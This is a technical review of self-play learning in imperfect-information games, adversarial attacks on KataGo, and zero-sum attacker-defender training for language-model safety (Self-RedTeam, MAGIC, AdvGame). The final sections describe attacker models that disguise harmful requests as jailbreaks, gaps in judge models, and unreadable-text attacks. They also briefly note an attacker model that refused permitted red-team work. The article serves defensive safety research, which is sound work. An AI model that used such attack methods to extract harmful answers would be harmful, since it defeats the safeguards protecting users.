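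For each algorithm and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds each. The second stage matters because the best of 50 results is usually partly lucky. The two stages totaled 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. In liar's dice and the two abrupt games, 10 million steps are too few to visit every information set, so the networks had to play many situations that had not come up in training.

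The generic methods did best and performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched or came close to them in a few cases but were usually worse. PSRO was mostly uncompetitive, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game.

The final exploitabilities appear only in a graph, but the algorithms also played each other, alternating seats, and an agent's loss in those matches is an exact lower bound on its exploitability. The last three columns of this table show each agent's loss to the generic method that did best against it.

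| Game | Information sets | Value to player 1 | NFSP | ESCHER | PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 15.7 million | 0.018 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Abrupt dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.384 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.550 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

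The true figures can be much higher. In an additional analysis of PSRO's settings, only a tenth of the combinations had exploitability below about 0.7 to 0.8 in the four board games, and the median was 1 or just under.

The generic methods never lost more than 0.03 per game to each other, but this doesn't show that they were close to equilibrium, because agents trained in similar ways can share weaknesses that none of them has learned to attack. In a check against earlier work, magnetic mirror descent had an exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark Hex, as measured by an approximate test.

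PSRO's one partial success was in classical dark Hex, where some runs found an exact equilibrium. This is probably because the first player can always win that game without randomizing, so a single good best response is enough to solve it. In most of the other games, PSRO would have to find many policies and mix them in the right proportions.

### What happened to the proofs

Exact algorithms can get close to equilibrium in these games. Rudolph and colleagues also ran versions that store every probability in a table and go through the whole game in each iteration. After 512 iterations, CFR+ had an exploitability of about 0.001 in abrupt dark Hex and 0.0005 in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe. ESCHER belongs to the same family, but its agents lost 0.26 per game in abrupt dark Hex and 0.19 in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe to opponents that were not designed to exploit them.

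ESCHER's proof assumes accurate regret estimates, which a network trained on a limited sample of games doesn't provide. ESCHER also explores by choosing actions uniformly at random, so it rarely sees the positions that follow several good moves in a row. For example, a player who picks at random among the untried cells of a nine-cell board makes any particular sequence of four moves about once in 3,000 games.

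NFSP and PSRO have a different difficulty, because they must solve a reinforcement-learning problem for each best response that the original algorithms compute exactly. With a fixed budget, training each response for longer means training fewer of them. When Rudolph and colleagues let PSRO train each response for up to 20 times as long, its results got worse. In phantom tic-tac-toe, the 10th-percentile exploitability across settings rose from 0.79 to 0.88. Double oracle can need very many rounds even with perfect responses, so better responses alone might not have been enough.

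Even exact fictitious play converged slowly. After 512 iterations, its exploitability was 0.19 in abrupt dark Hex and 0.29 in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe. The formula in that part of the paper leaves out the division by two, so these figures may be full duality gaps. Either way, they are in the same range as those of good neural networks. An algorithm proven to converge eventually can easily be more exploitable when training stops than one without such a proof.

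The generic methods also have some theory behind them. Policy gradients with a suitable penalty for moving away from a reference strategy provably approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if the strategy is stored in a table. As with the older methods, the proof does not extend to neural networks.

Previous researchers may have underrated PPO because they used the wrong settings. Across the five games, the generic methods did best on average when the weight on the randomness bonus was between 0.05 and 0.2. Seven popular software libraries set this weight between 0 and 0.01 by default. Those defaults suit problems with one learner, where the best strategy usually involves no randomness. In a game like matching pennies, however, a player who stops randomising is as exploitable as possible.

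Rudolph and colleagues expected the generic methods to win, and they acknowledge that their tuning of the other algorithms therefore deserves extra scrutiny. They mostly took each algorithm's starting settings from existing software, but gave the generic methods a randomness bonus of 0.05 because earlier work had found that it helped. For most parameters, they searched values within a factor of eight of the starting value, so the best settings for the other algorithms may have been outside that range.

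They also tested only one version from each family, although dozens of variants exist, and for NFSP and PSRO they used the original. Four of the five games are similar, and preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps. The researchers do not claim to have proved their hypothesis. I think the results are strong evidence that a convergence proof for the exact algorithm is a poor reason to choose its neural version, and weaker evidence about which method is best.

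### Less noisy policy gradients

The generic methods have since improved. PPO adjusts the probability of each action according to its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the player's average at that point. Fan and Farina (2026) point out in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that the usual way of estimating the advantage is noisier in games whose equilibria are mixed.

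Suppose player 1 shows heads in matching pennies and player 2 then chooses by flipping a fair coin. Heads and tails are equally good for player 1, so the true advantage of heads is 0. The usual method estimates this advantage from changes in the predicted result over the rest of the game. Its standard settings are close to their limit, so it estimates the advantage as nearly 1 if player 2's coin matches and nearly −1 if it doesn't. This noise comes from player 2's coin, so better predictions can't remove it. When a single learner trains alone, the noise fades because its play usually becomes less random, but two players at a mixed equilibrium have to keep randomising.

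Fan and Farina's algorithm, VRPO, trains a network to predict the value of each action, using information hidden from the players during the game. The estimate can then average over everything player 2 might have done, which gives 0 in the example if the predictions are exact. VRPO took 4% to 7% longer per round of training than a comparable version of PPO on the three games where Fan and Farina measured exploitability.

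| Game | PPO | Magnetic mirror descent | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt dark Hex | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.079 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.090 |
| Liar's dice | 0.111 | 0.115 | 0.092 |

Fan and Farina report that VRPO is over 15% less exploitable than every tuned alternative. They also tested different penalties for straying from random play. VRPO's best penalty was the one used in the main experiments, but several competitors did better with half that penalty. With each algorithm at its best penalty from that test, VRPO's lead over the best competitor shrinks to about 9% in abrupt dark Hex, 14% in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe and 3% in liar's dice.

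An exploitability of 0.092 in liar's dice means a worst-case opponent would win about 54.6% of games. That is respectable for a network, but in the two board games VRPO is still at least 65 times as exploitable as CFR+ with a full table.

### Adversaries against KataGo

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to choose a move. KataGo learns by playing itself and imitating the results of its search. The number of visits, roughly how many positions it examines per move, controls how strongly it plays.

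Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. During its search, the adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it couldn't see the network's weights. The adversary trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

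The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early when KataGo played without search. After Wang and colleagues blocked that attack, a new adversary exploited a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones, surrounds the ring, and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until just before the capture. This adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

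The adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from its games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

These losses show that KataGo is far from an equilibrium strategy. An equilibrium player who alternated colours would at least break even on average, and access to a frozen copy would not help the opponent. If the games were split evenly between the colours, a 97.3% loss rate means an exploitability of at least 0.95, where the maximum is 1.

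The losses do not contradict the theorems about self-play, because no theorem covers KataGo's procedure. KataGo trains mainly against its current self, uses a network that makes errors, and plays its latest strategy instead of an average of its strategies over training.

KataGo's record also shows that the absence of a known weakness is little evidence that an agent is hard to exploit. Players had used KataGo as an opponent and analyst since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the ring before they did. Training their adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

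### Defences that stop only the known attack

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The new versions soon beat the original adversary, but not retrained adversaries. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked two of these versions and tried two other defences. The last column assumes that each player takes Black and White equally often.

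| Version of KataGo or similar program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Exploitability is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 0.30 |
| More attack positions added, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 0.12 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 0 |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 0.56 |

The nine-round defence alternated between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against that adversary. With enough search, each new version of KataGo beat nearly all the adversaries it had trained against. The final adversary still won 42% of games after using about a quarter as much computing power as the defence.

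A 42% win rate gives no lower bound on exploitability, since an equilibrium player could also lose that often to a strong opponent. But losing that often is alarming when the opponent's main skill is a trick that humans easily learn to avoid. Another adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games against 512 visits of search but only 4% against 4,096. More search can therefore protect against one version of the attack but fail against another.

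The transformer experiment tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. A transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, but it had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a player facing only copies of itself may never have a reason to explore the positions that expose it. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another architecture would help.

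They suggest that PSRO or R-NaD might discover these attacks during training. In principle, both methods respond to more than a learner's latest version, but the results in the five smaller games are a reason for caution. Either method would find a ring attack only if the responses it learns include one. Retrained adversaries found new variants of the attack every time, which suggests that the search is feasible but has to continue for far more than nine rounds.

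### Nim

Nobody knows the perfect move in most Go positions, but a simple formula gives it in Nim, where players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can find the right move by writing the heap sizes in binary, one above another, and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move is losing. Otherwise, they can win by making a move that leaves every count even.

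With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the binary numbers are 011, 100 and 101. Only the middle column has an odd number of ones, so the winning move is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1.

In *Impartial Games: A Challenge for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Riis (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Nim. AlphaZero is the self-play system on which KataGo's training is based. The programs learned to play well on very small boards, but learning became much harder as the boards grew. Zhou and Riis attribute this to neural networks' difficulty learning parity, which is whether a number is odd or even.

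Parity is hard to learn gradually because knowing only part of a position is almost useless. If one heap is hidden, a player can't tell from the others who is winning, because that depends on the hidden heap's exact size. A network that has learned most of the pattern may therefore do little better than guessing.

Zhou and Riis also distinguish a champion, who wins from the starting position, from an expert, who finds the right move in every position. A champion needs only an equilibrium strategy, while an expert must also play correctly in positions that equilibrium play never reaches. If the first player can win but makes one wrong move, a perfect opponent wins every time, so the exploitability of a program that always makes the same moves is either 0 or 1.

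### Victories over champions

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Ataraxos learned by regularised self-play similar to magnetic mirror descent, with the pull towards random play and the size of its updates reduced together during training.

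In Generals.io, two players expand armies across a map they can only partly see. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent with PPO and a randomness bonus, always against its current self. The agent topped the public one-on-one rankings for ten weeks in a row and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

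These are further signs that simple policy gradients can produce very strong play in large games. But exploitability depends on the worst-case opponent, so beating a champion doesn't show how much a better opponent could win. KataGo was also far stronger than any human when the adversary beat it.

The match with Niemeijer was a somewhat better test than most because he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned an extra \$100 for each win. The two leading Generals.io players also had many games to learn the agent's habits. Still, 20 or even 256 games are far fewer than an adversary plays in training, and a person may not think of a strategy as strange as the one that beat KataGo.

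Sokota and colleagues did encounter exploitable versions during development. When they reduced the pull towards random play too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play became too predictable and was often easy to exploit. Search is another possible source of error, because it infers the opponent's hidden pieces by assuming, as unsafe solving does, that the opponent has played as Ataraxos would have. The search then changes the strategy only to a limited extent, which should reduce the risk but doesn't guarantee safety.

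Both agents used a running average of the network's weights from recent training. Straka and colleagues found that the averaged network consistently played better than the latest one. Averaging the weights smooths out the effects of individual updates, but it doesn't produce the average strategy in the convergence proofs.

Settings chosen to win matches can make an agent more exploitable. Fan and Farina's poker agent beat Slumbot, a strong poker program, by 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands, with a standard error of 19 thousandths. For this match, they sharpened the agent's probabilities to remove odd actions left over from exploration, which also turns a 60–40 choice between two actions into about 98–2. That may do no harm against a program that doesn't adapt, but an opponent who studied the agent could exploit it. Fan and Farina left the probabilities unchanged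 when they measured exploitability in the smaller games.

A more informative test of Ataraxos or the Generals.io agent would be to freeze it and train an adversary against it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. Even a failed attack would be better evidence of how exploitable the agent is than another win over a champion. Ataraxos's self-play training took 16 GPUs one week, or 112 GPU-days. An attack using the same share of training compute as the one on KataGo would take about 16 GPU-days against the network alone, and more against the full program with search.

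## Equilibrium as a safety argument for language models

Language models also face people who study them for weaknesses. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for wordings, called jailbreaks, that get a harmful answer anyway. A guarantee against every opponent would be very useful because developers can't foresee every prompt. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that self-play could in principle provide one.

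Self-RedTeam uses one language model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a seed prompt, either disguising a harmful request better or making a harmless one look suspicious while keeping it harmless. The defender answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate judge model labels the prompt and the answer, and these labels determine the rewards, which are zero-sum apart from some extra terms.

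### The theorem as a worst-case guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove their theorem for a simplified game in which the attacker picks a prompt $a$ and the defender replies with $d$. The defender's reward $r(a,d)$ is −1 for an unsafe reply and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. A refusal earns 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. The attacker receives $-r(a,d)$. The theorem is that in any Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt has a reward of at least 0 and is therefore safe.

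They argue by contradiction, but the result also follows directly from the fact that an equilibrium strategy secures the value of the game against every opponent. Take the defender as player 1. A defender who refuses everything gets 0, so the value $v$ is at least 0. One available attacker strategy is to send the same prompt $a$ every time, and the equilibrium defender $\pi^*$ must secure the value against that too:

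$$\mathbb{E}_{d\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid a)}\,[r(a,d)]\;\ge\;v\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every prompt }a.$$

The bound covers prompts that nobody has thought of yet, but a defender who refuses everything also meets it. If there is one prompt for which no reply scores higher than a refusal, the attacker can keep the defender's reward from exceeding 0 by sending it. The value of the game is then exactly 0, and refusing everything is an equilibrium strategy. Helpfulness has to come from the details of the reward or from other training.

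### What the judge rewards

The rewards in training differ from those in the theorem. The defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether the reply is safe, and another depending on whether it refused when it should have. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, use a similar scheme in a later system, with amounts of 1 and 0.5. The defender's reward is then:

| | Refuses | Answers safely | Answers unsafely |
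|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| **Harmless request** | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Refusing everything now earns at least 0.5 instead of 0. The theorem requires only that a refusal never earn less than 0, which holds as long as the refusal amount doesn't exceed the safety amount.

These rewards would support the stronger conclusion that an exact equilibrium defender refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one, provided it can always tell the two apart. This follows because a defender with that ability can secure the maximum reward of 1.5 on every prompt.

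Even this does not ensure good answers, since any safe answer to a harmless request earns the same reward, 1.5. After self-play alone, Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, fell from 36.9% to 21.0% on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a GPT-4 model. A version trained without hidden reasoning scored 37.7%, so the game probably didn't cause the drop, but its rewards did nothing to prevent it. Liu and colleagues raised the score to 38.1% by also training the model on answers written by the original model. This weakened the defence somewhat. Disguised harmful prompts succeeded 37.2% of the time, compared with 27.2% after self-play alone and 74.2% for the original model.

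The theorem also defines "safe" as whatever the judge scores at 0 or above. If the judge mistakes a harmful answer for a safe one, the attacker isn't rewarded for eliciting it and the defender isn't penalized for giving it, so more self-play won't correct the mistake.

Results from Wen and colleagues suggest that measured safety depends heavily on the judge. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on 320 plainly harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. The share of replies rated harmful fell from 25.0% to 1.9% with Qwen3Guard, the judge they used in training, but only from 25.6% to 13.4% with GPT-4o. Self-RedTeam's version of the model, trained with a different judge, shows a similar gap, with 4.7% rated harmful by Qwen3Guard and 19.4% by GPT-4o, so MAGIC's overfitting to its own judge can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues found that safety still improved when they trained with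 one judge and tested with another.

### Shaping rewards as rules of the game

Self-RedTeam adds rewards that are not zero-sum. The attacker and defender each earn one for using the required format, and the attacker earns another for preserving the seed prompt's harmful or harmless intent. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues treat these rewards as rules that restrict each player's strategies. The remaining payoffs are zero-sum, and they conclude that the theorem applies unchanged.

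The argument doesn't quite hold, because the proof relied on a defender that refuses everything, and one of the rules forbids refusing harmless requests. The argument can be repaired by assuming that some permitted defender earns at least 0 on every prompt, for example by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones safely. But such a defender has to recognise which requests are harmful, and the attacker's purpose is to make that difficult.

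The rules also limit which prompts the attacker can write, so the guarantee covers only those prompts. Real attackers don't have to start from one of the training seeds, and they can spread a request over several messages.

Training penalises rule-breaking instead of preventing it. If the attacker's penalty is $c$, it will send a forbidden prompt only if that lowers the defender's expected reward by more than $c$ compared with the best permitted prompt. An equilibrium defender can therefore do up to $c$ worse on forbidden prompts than on the attacker's best permitted prompt. Larger penalties bring the trained game closer to the one with strict rules, as Liu and colleagues point out, but they also weaken the protection against attackers who ignore the rules.

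### A guarantee for every reply

The inequality above limits only the expected reward. Suppose the game's value is 0 and the equilibrium attacker never sends a certain prompt. The defender could reply to that prompt with an excellent safe answer half the time, earning 1, and an unsafe answer the other half, earning −1. The average is 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to this prompt, and the players are still in equilibrium. Liu and colleagues' proof misses this case because it assumes the defender gives a single reply with a single reward. The problem arises only for prompts that the attacker never sends, because best responses to the prompts it does send earn at least as much as a refusal.

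MAGIC closes the gap by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best response to every prompt, including prompts that the attacker would never send. Let $M(a)$ be the highest reward available for prompt $a$. A best response uses only replies that earn $M(a)$. Some safe fallback earns at least 0, so $M(a)\ge0$. Every reply the defender might give therefore earns at least 0, and so is safe.

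The proof assumes that a highest reward exists, which is true if replies have a maximum length. It also makes the stronger assumption that the defender responds optimally to every prompt, including those it never saw in training. Given this, the proof does not depend on the attacker or on opposed rewards, because a defender that always gives the best possible reply will never give an unsafe one, however it was trained.

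The certainty also disappears if the defender is even slightly suboptimal. If its expected reward on some prompt is $\varepsilon$ below the best, and unsafe replies earn $g$ less than the best reply, it could reply unsafely with probability up to $\varepsilon/g$. For a harmful request in the table, $g$ is 3, so a defender that falls short by 0.03 could reply unsafely 1% of the time.

MAGIC's theorem also doesn't match its training because the refusal reward depends on whether the seed was harmful, but the defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If the attacker can turn a harmful and a harmless seed into the same prompt, no reply earns 1.5 in both cases. The safety conclusion still holds, because a safe refusal earns at least 0.5 whatever the seed was and an unsafe reply earns at most −0.5. But the incentive to answer harmless requests is weaker than it appears from the table.

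Wen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium for a large language model. They approximate one with two separate models, training each in turn while the other stays frozen.

### Giving up opposed rewards

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2026) uses a non-zero-sum game. If the attacker's reward is just the negative of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good way of declining. An attacker that discovers this has little reason to look for prompts that produce harmful answers, so the defender gets little practice against them.

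In AdvGame, a system by Paulus and colleagues, the attacker earns rewards for getting the defender to comply with a harmful request or to deflect a harmless one by offering safe information on a related subject. The judge compares pairs of replies instead of scoring each one, because Paulus and colleagues consider language models more reliable at comparisons.

Their objection is about learning rather than equilibrium. In an exact zero-sum equilibrium, the defender would have to withstand prompts that cause gibberish as well as those that cause harm. Training could plausibly get stuck long before that point, but their main ablation table doesn't isolate the effect of changing the attacker's reward.

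The general argument that an equilibrium strategy is safe against every opponent no longer applies when the players' rewards aren't opposed. AdvGame keeps some protection because the defender moves second. The defender's best reply to a given prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends that prompt, provided the defender is given the original seed. Paulus and colleagues use this to show that the game has a unique equilibrium. However, the trained defender isn't given the seed and has to infer from the prompt whether the request is harmful.

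Even the exact equilibrium doesn't rule out unsafe replies. Like magnetic mirror descent, AdvGame penalises each player for moving away from a reference strategy, here the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The defender's equilibrium strategy is

$$\pi^*(d\mid a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(d\mid a)\,e^{R(a,d)/\beta},$$

where $R$ is the defender's reward for a given seed and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Any reply the original model could give therefore remains possible. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Paulus and colleagues used, a reply that earns 1 less than another becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to it. Self-RedTeam has a similar penalty with a strength of 0.01, which its theorem leaves out, while MAGIC sets the penalty to zero.

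Paulus and colleagues also use separate models for the two roles. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is an unsafe defender. This objection applies equally to *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which describes another zero-sum system in which one model plays both roles.

### Measured safety and helpfulness

All three main papers tested Qwen2.5-7B. The first two results columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded (lower is better), and the last two measure helpfulness (higher is better).

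| Tests by | Model | Disguised harmful prompts | Prepared HarmBench attacks | Disguised harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Original | 86.4 | 27.8 | 99.2 | 33.4 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 48.9 | 16.1 | 97.9 | 34.9 |
| Wen and colleagues | Original | 70.1 | 36.3 | 99.2 | 33.7 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 44.2 | 23.7 | 98.0 | 34.3 |
| | MAGIC | 19.8 | 5.5 | 96.8 | 33.2 |
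| Paulus and colleagues | Original | 69.6 | 31.6 | 100.0 | 29.9 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 41.1 | 16.8 | 98.4 | 28.6 |
| | AdvGame | 8.5 | 4.7 | 94.4 | 27.6 |

The papers used different judges, so only figures from the same tests are comparable. Each method made this model much safer but slightly less helpful. Other models lost more helpfulness. AdvGame's version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 69.9% of the disguised harmless prompts, down from 98.8%, and MAGIC lowered Qwen2.5-14B's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 38.1% to 31.0%.

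It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from an adaptive attacker. When Paulus and colleagues stopped training the attacker to find jailbreaks, the success rate of disguised harmful prompts against Qwen2.5-7B rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. When Wen and colleagues froze their attacker, the success rate fell from 19.8% to 12.7%, but the defender answered fewer harmless prompts and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate dropped to 23.5%. An adaptive attacker seems to improve the balance between safety and helpfulness, though it doesn't always make the defender harder to attack.

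### Distance from equilibrium

None of the three papers measures exploitability, and in the theorem's game a developer would learn very little from it. If one prompt reliably produces an unsafe answer, an attacker can send it every time and keep the defender's payoff at −1. The defender's exploitability is then at least 1, whether it has one such weakness or millions.

A more useful measure would draw harmful seeds at random and let the attacker choose the worst rewrite of each. Any particular attack's success rate is a lower bound on this attacker's, and both would be zero at an exact equilibrium with a perfect judge. In each paper's adaptive tests on its trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, the most successful single-prompt attack worked 33.6% of the time against Self-RedTeam, 54.7% against MAGIC and 25.3% against AdvGame. Disagreement between judges probably accounts for some of these successes,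 but GPT-4o counted only 13.4% of MAGIC's replies as harmful when the same requests were not disguised. AdvGame's 25.3% comes from an attack that adds unreadable text, a type of attack that Paulus and colleagues deliberately left out of training. No readable attack they tried succeeded more than 11.3% of the time.

The most direct evidence of convergence comes from Wen and colleagues, who played attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. The results levelled off, which they interpret as reaching an equilibrium. But results also level off when an attacker stops finding improvements that a better attacker could find, as the adversaries trained against KataGo showed in Go. On 600 harmful prompts, MAGIC's trained attacker succeeded against the final defender 9.0% of the time, compared with 10.5% for a model with no attack training.

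When Self-RedTeam used Llama 3.1 8B as both attacker and defender, the attacker refused to write the attack about 25% of the time in a sample from the second half of training, apparently because the defender's caution carried over through the shared weights. The Qwen models refused in about 0.1% of cases or fewer. The Llama defender still became safer on most tests, but the attacker refused too often to be close to a best response.
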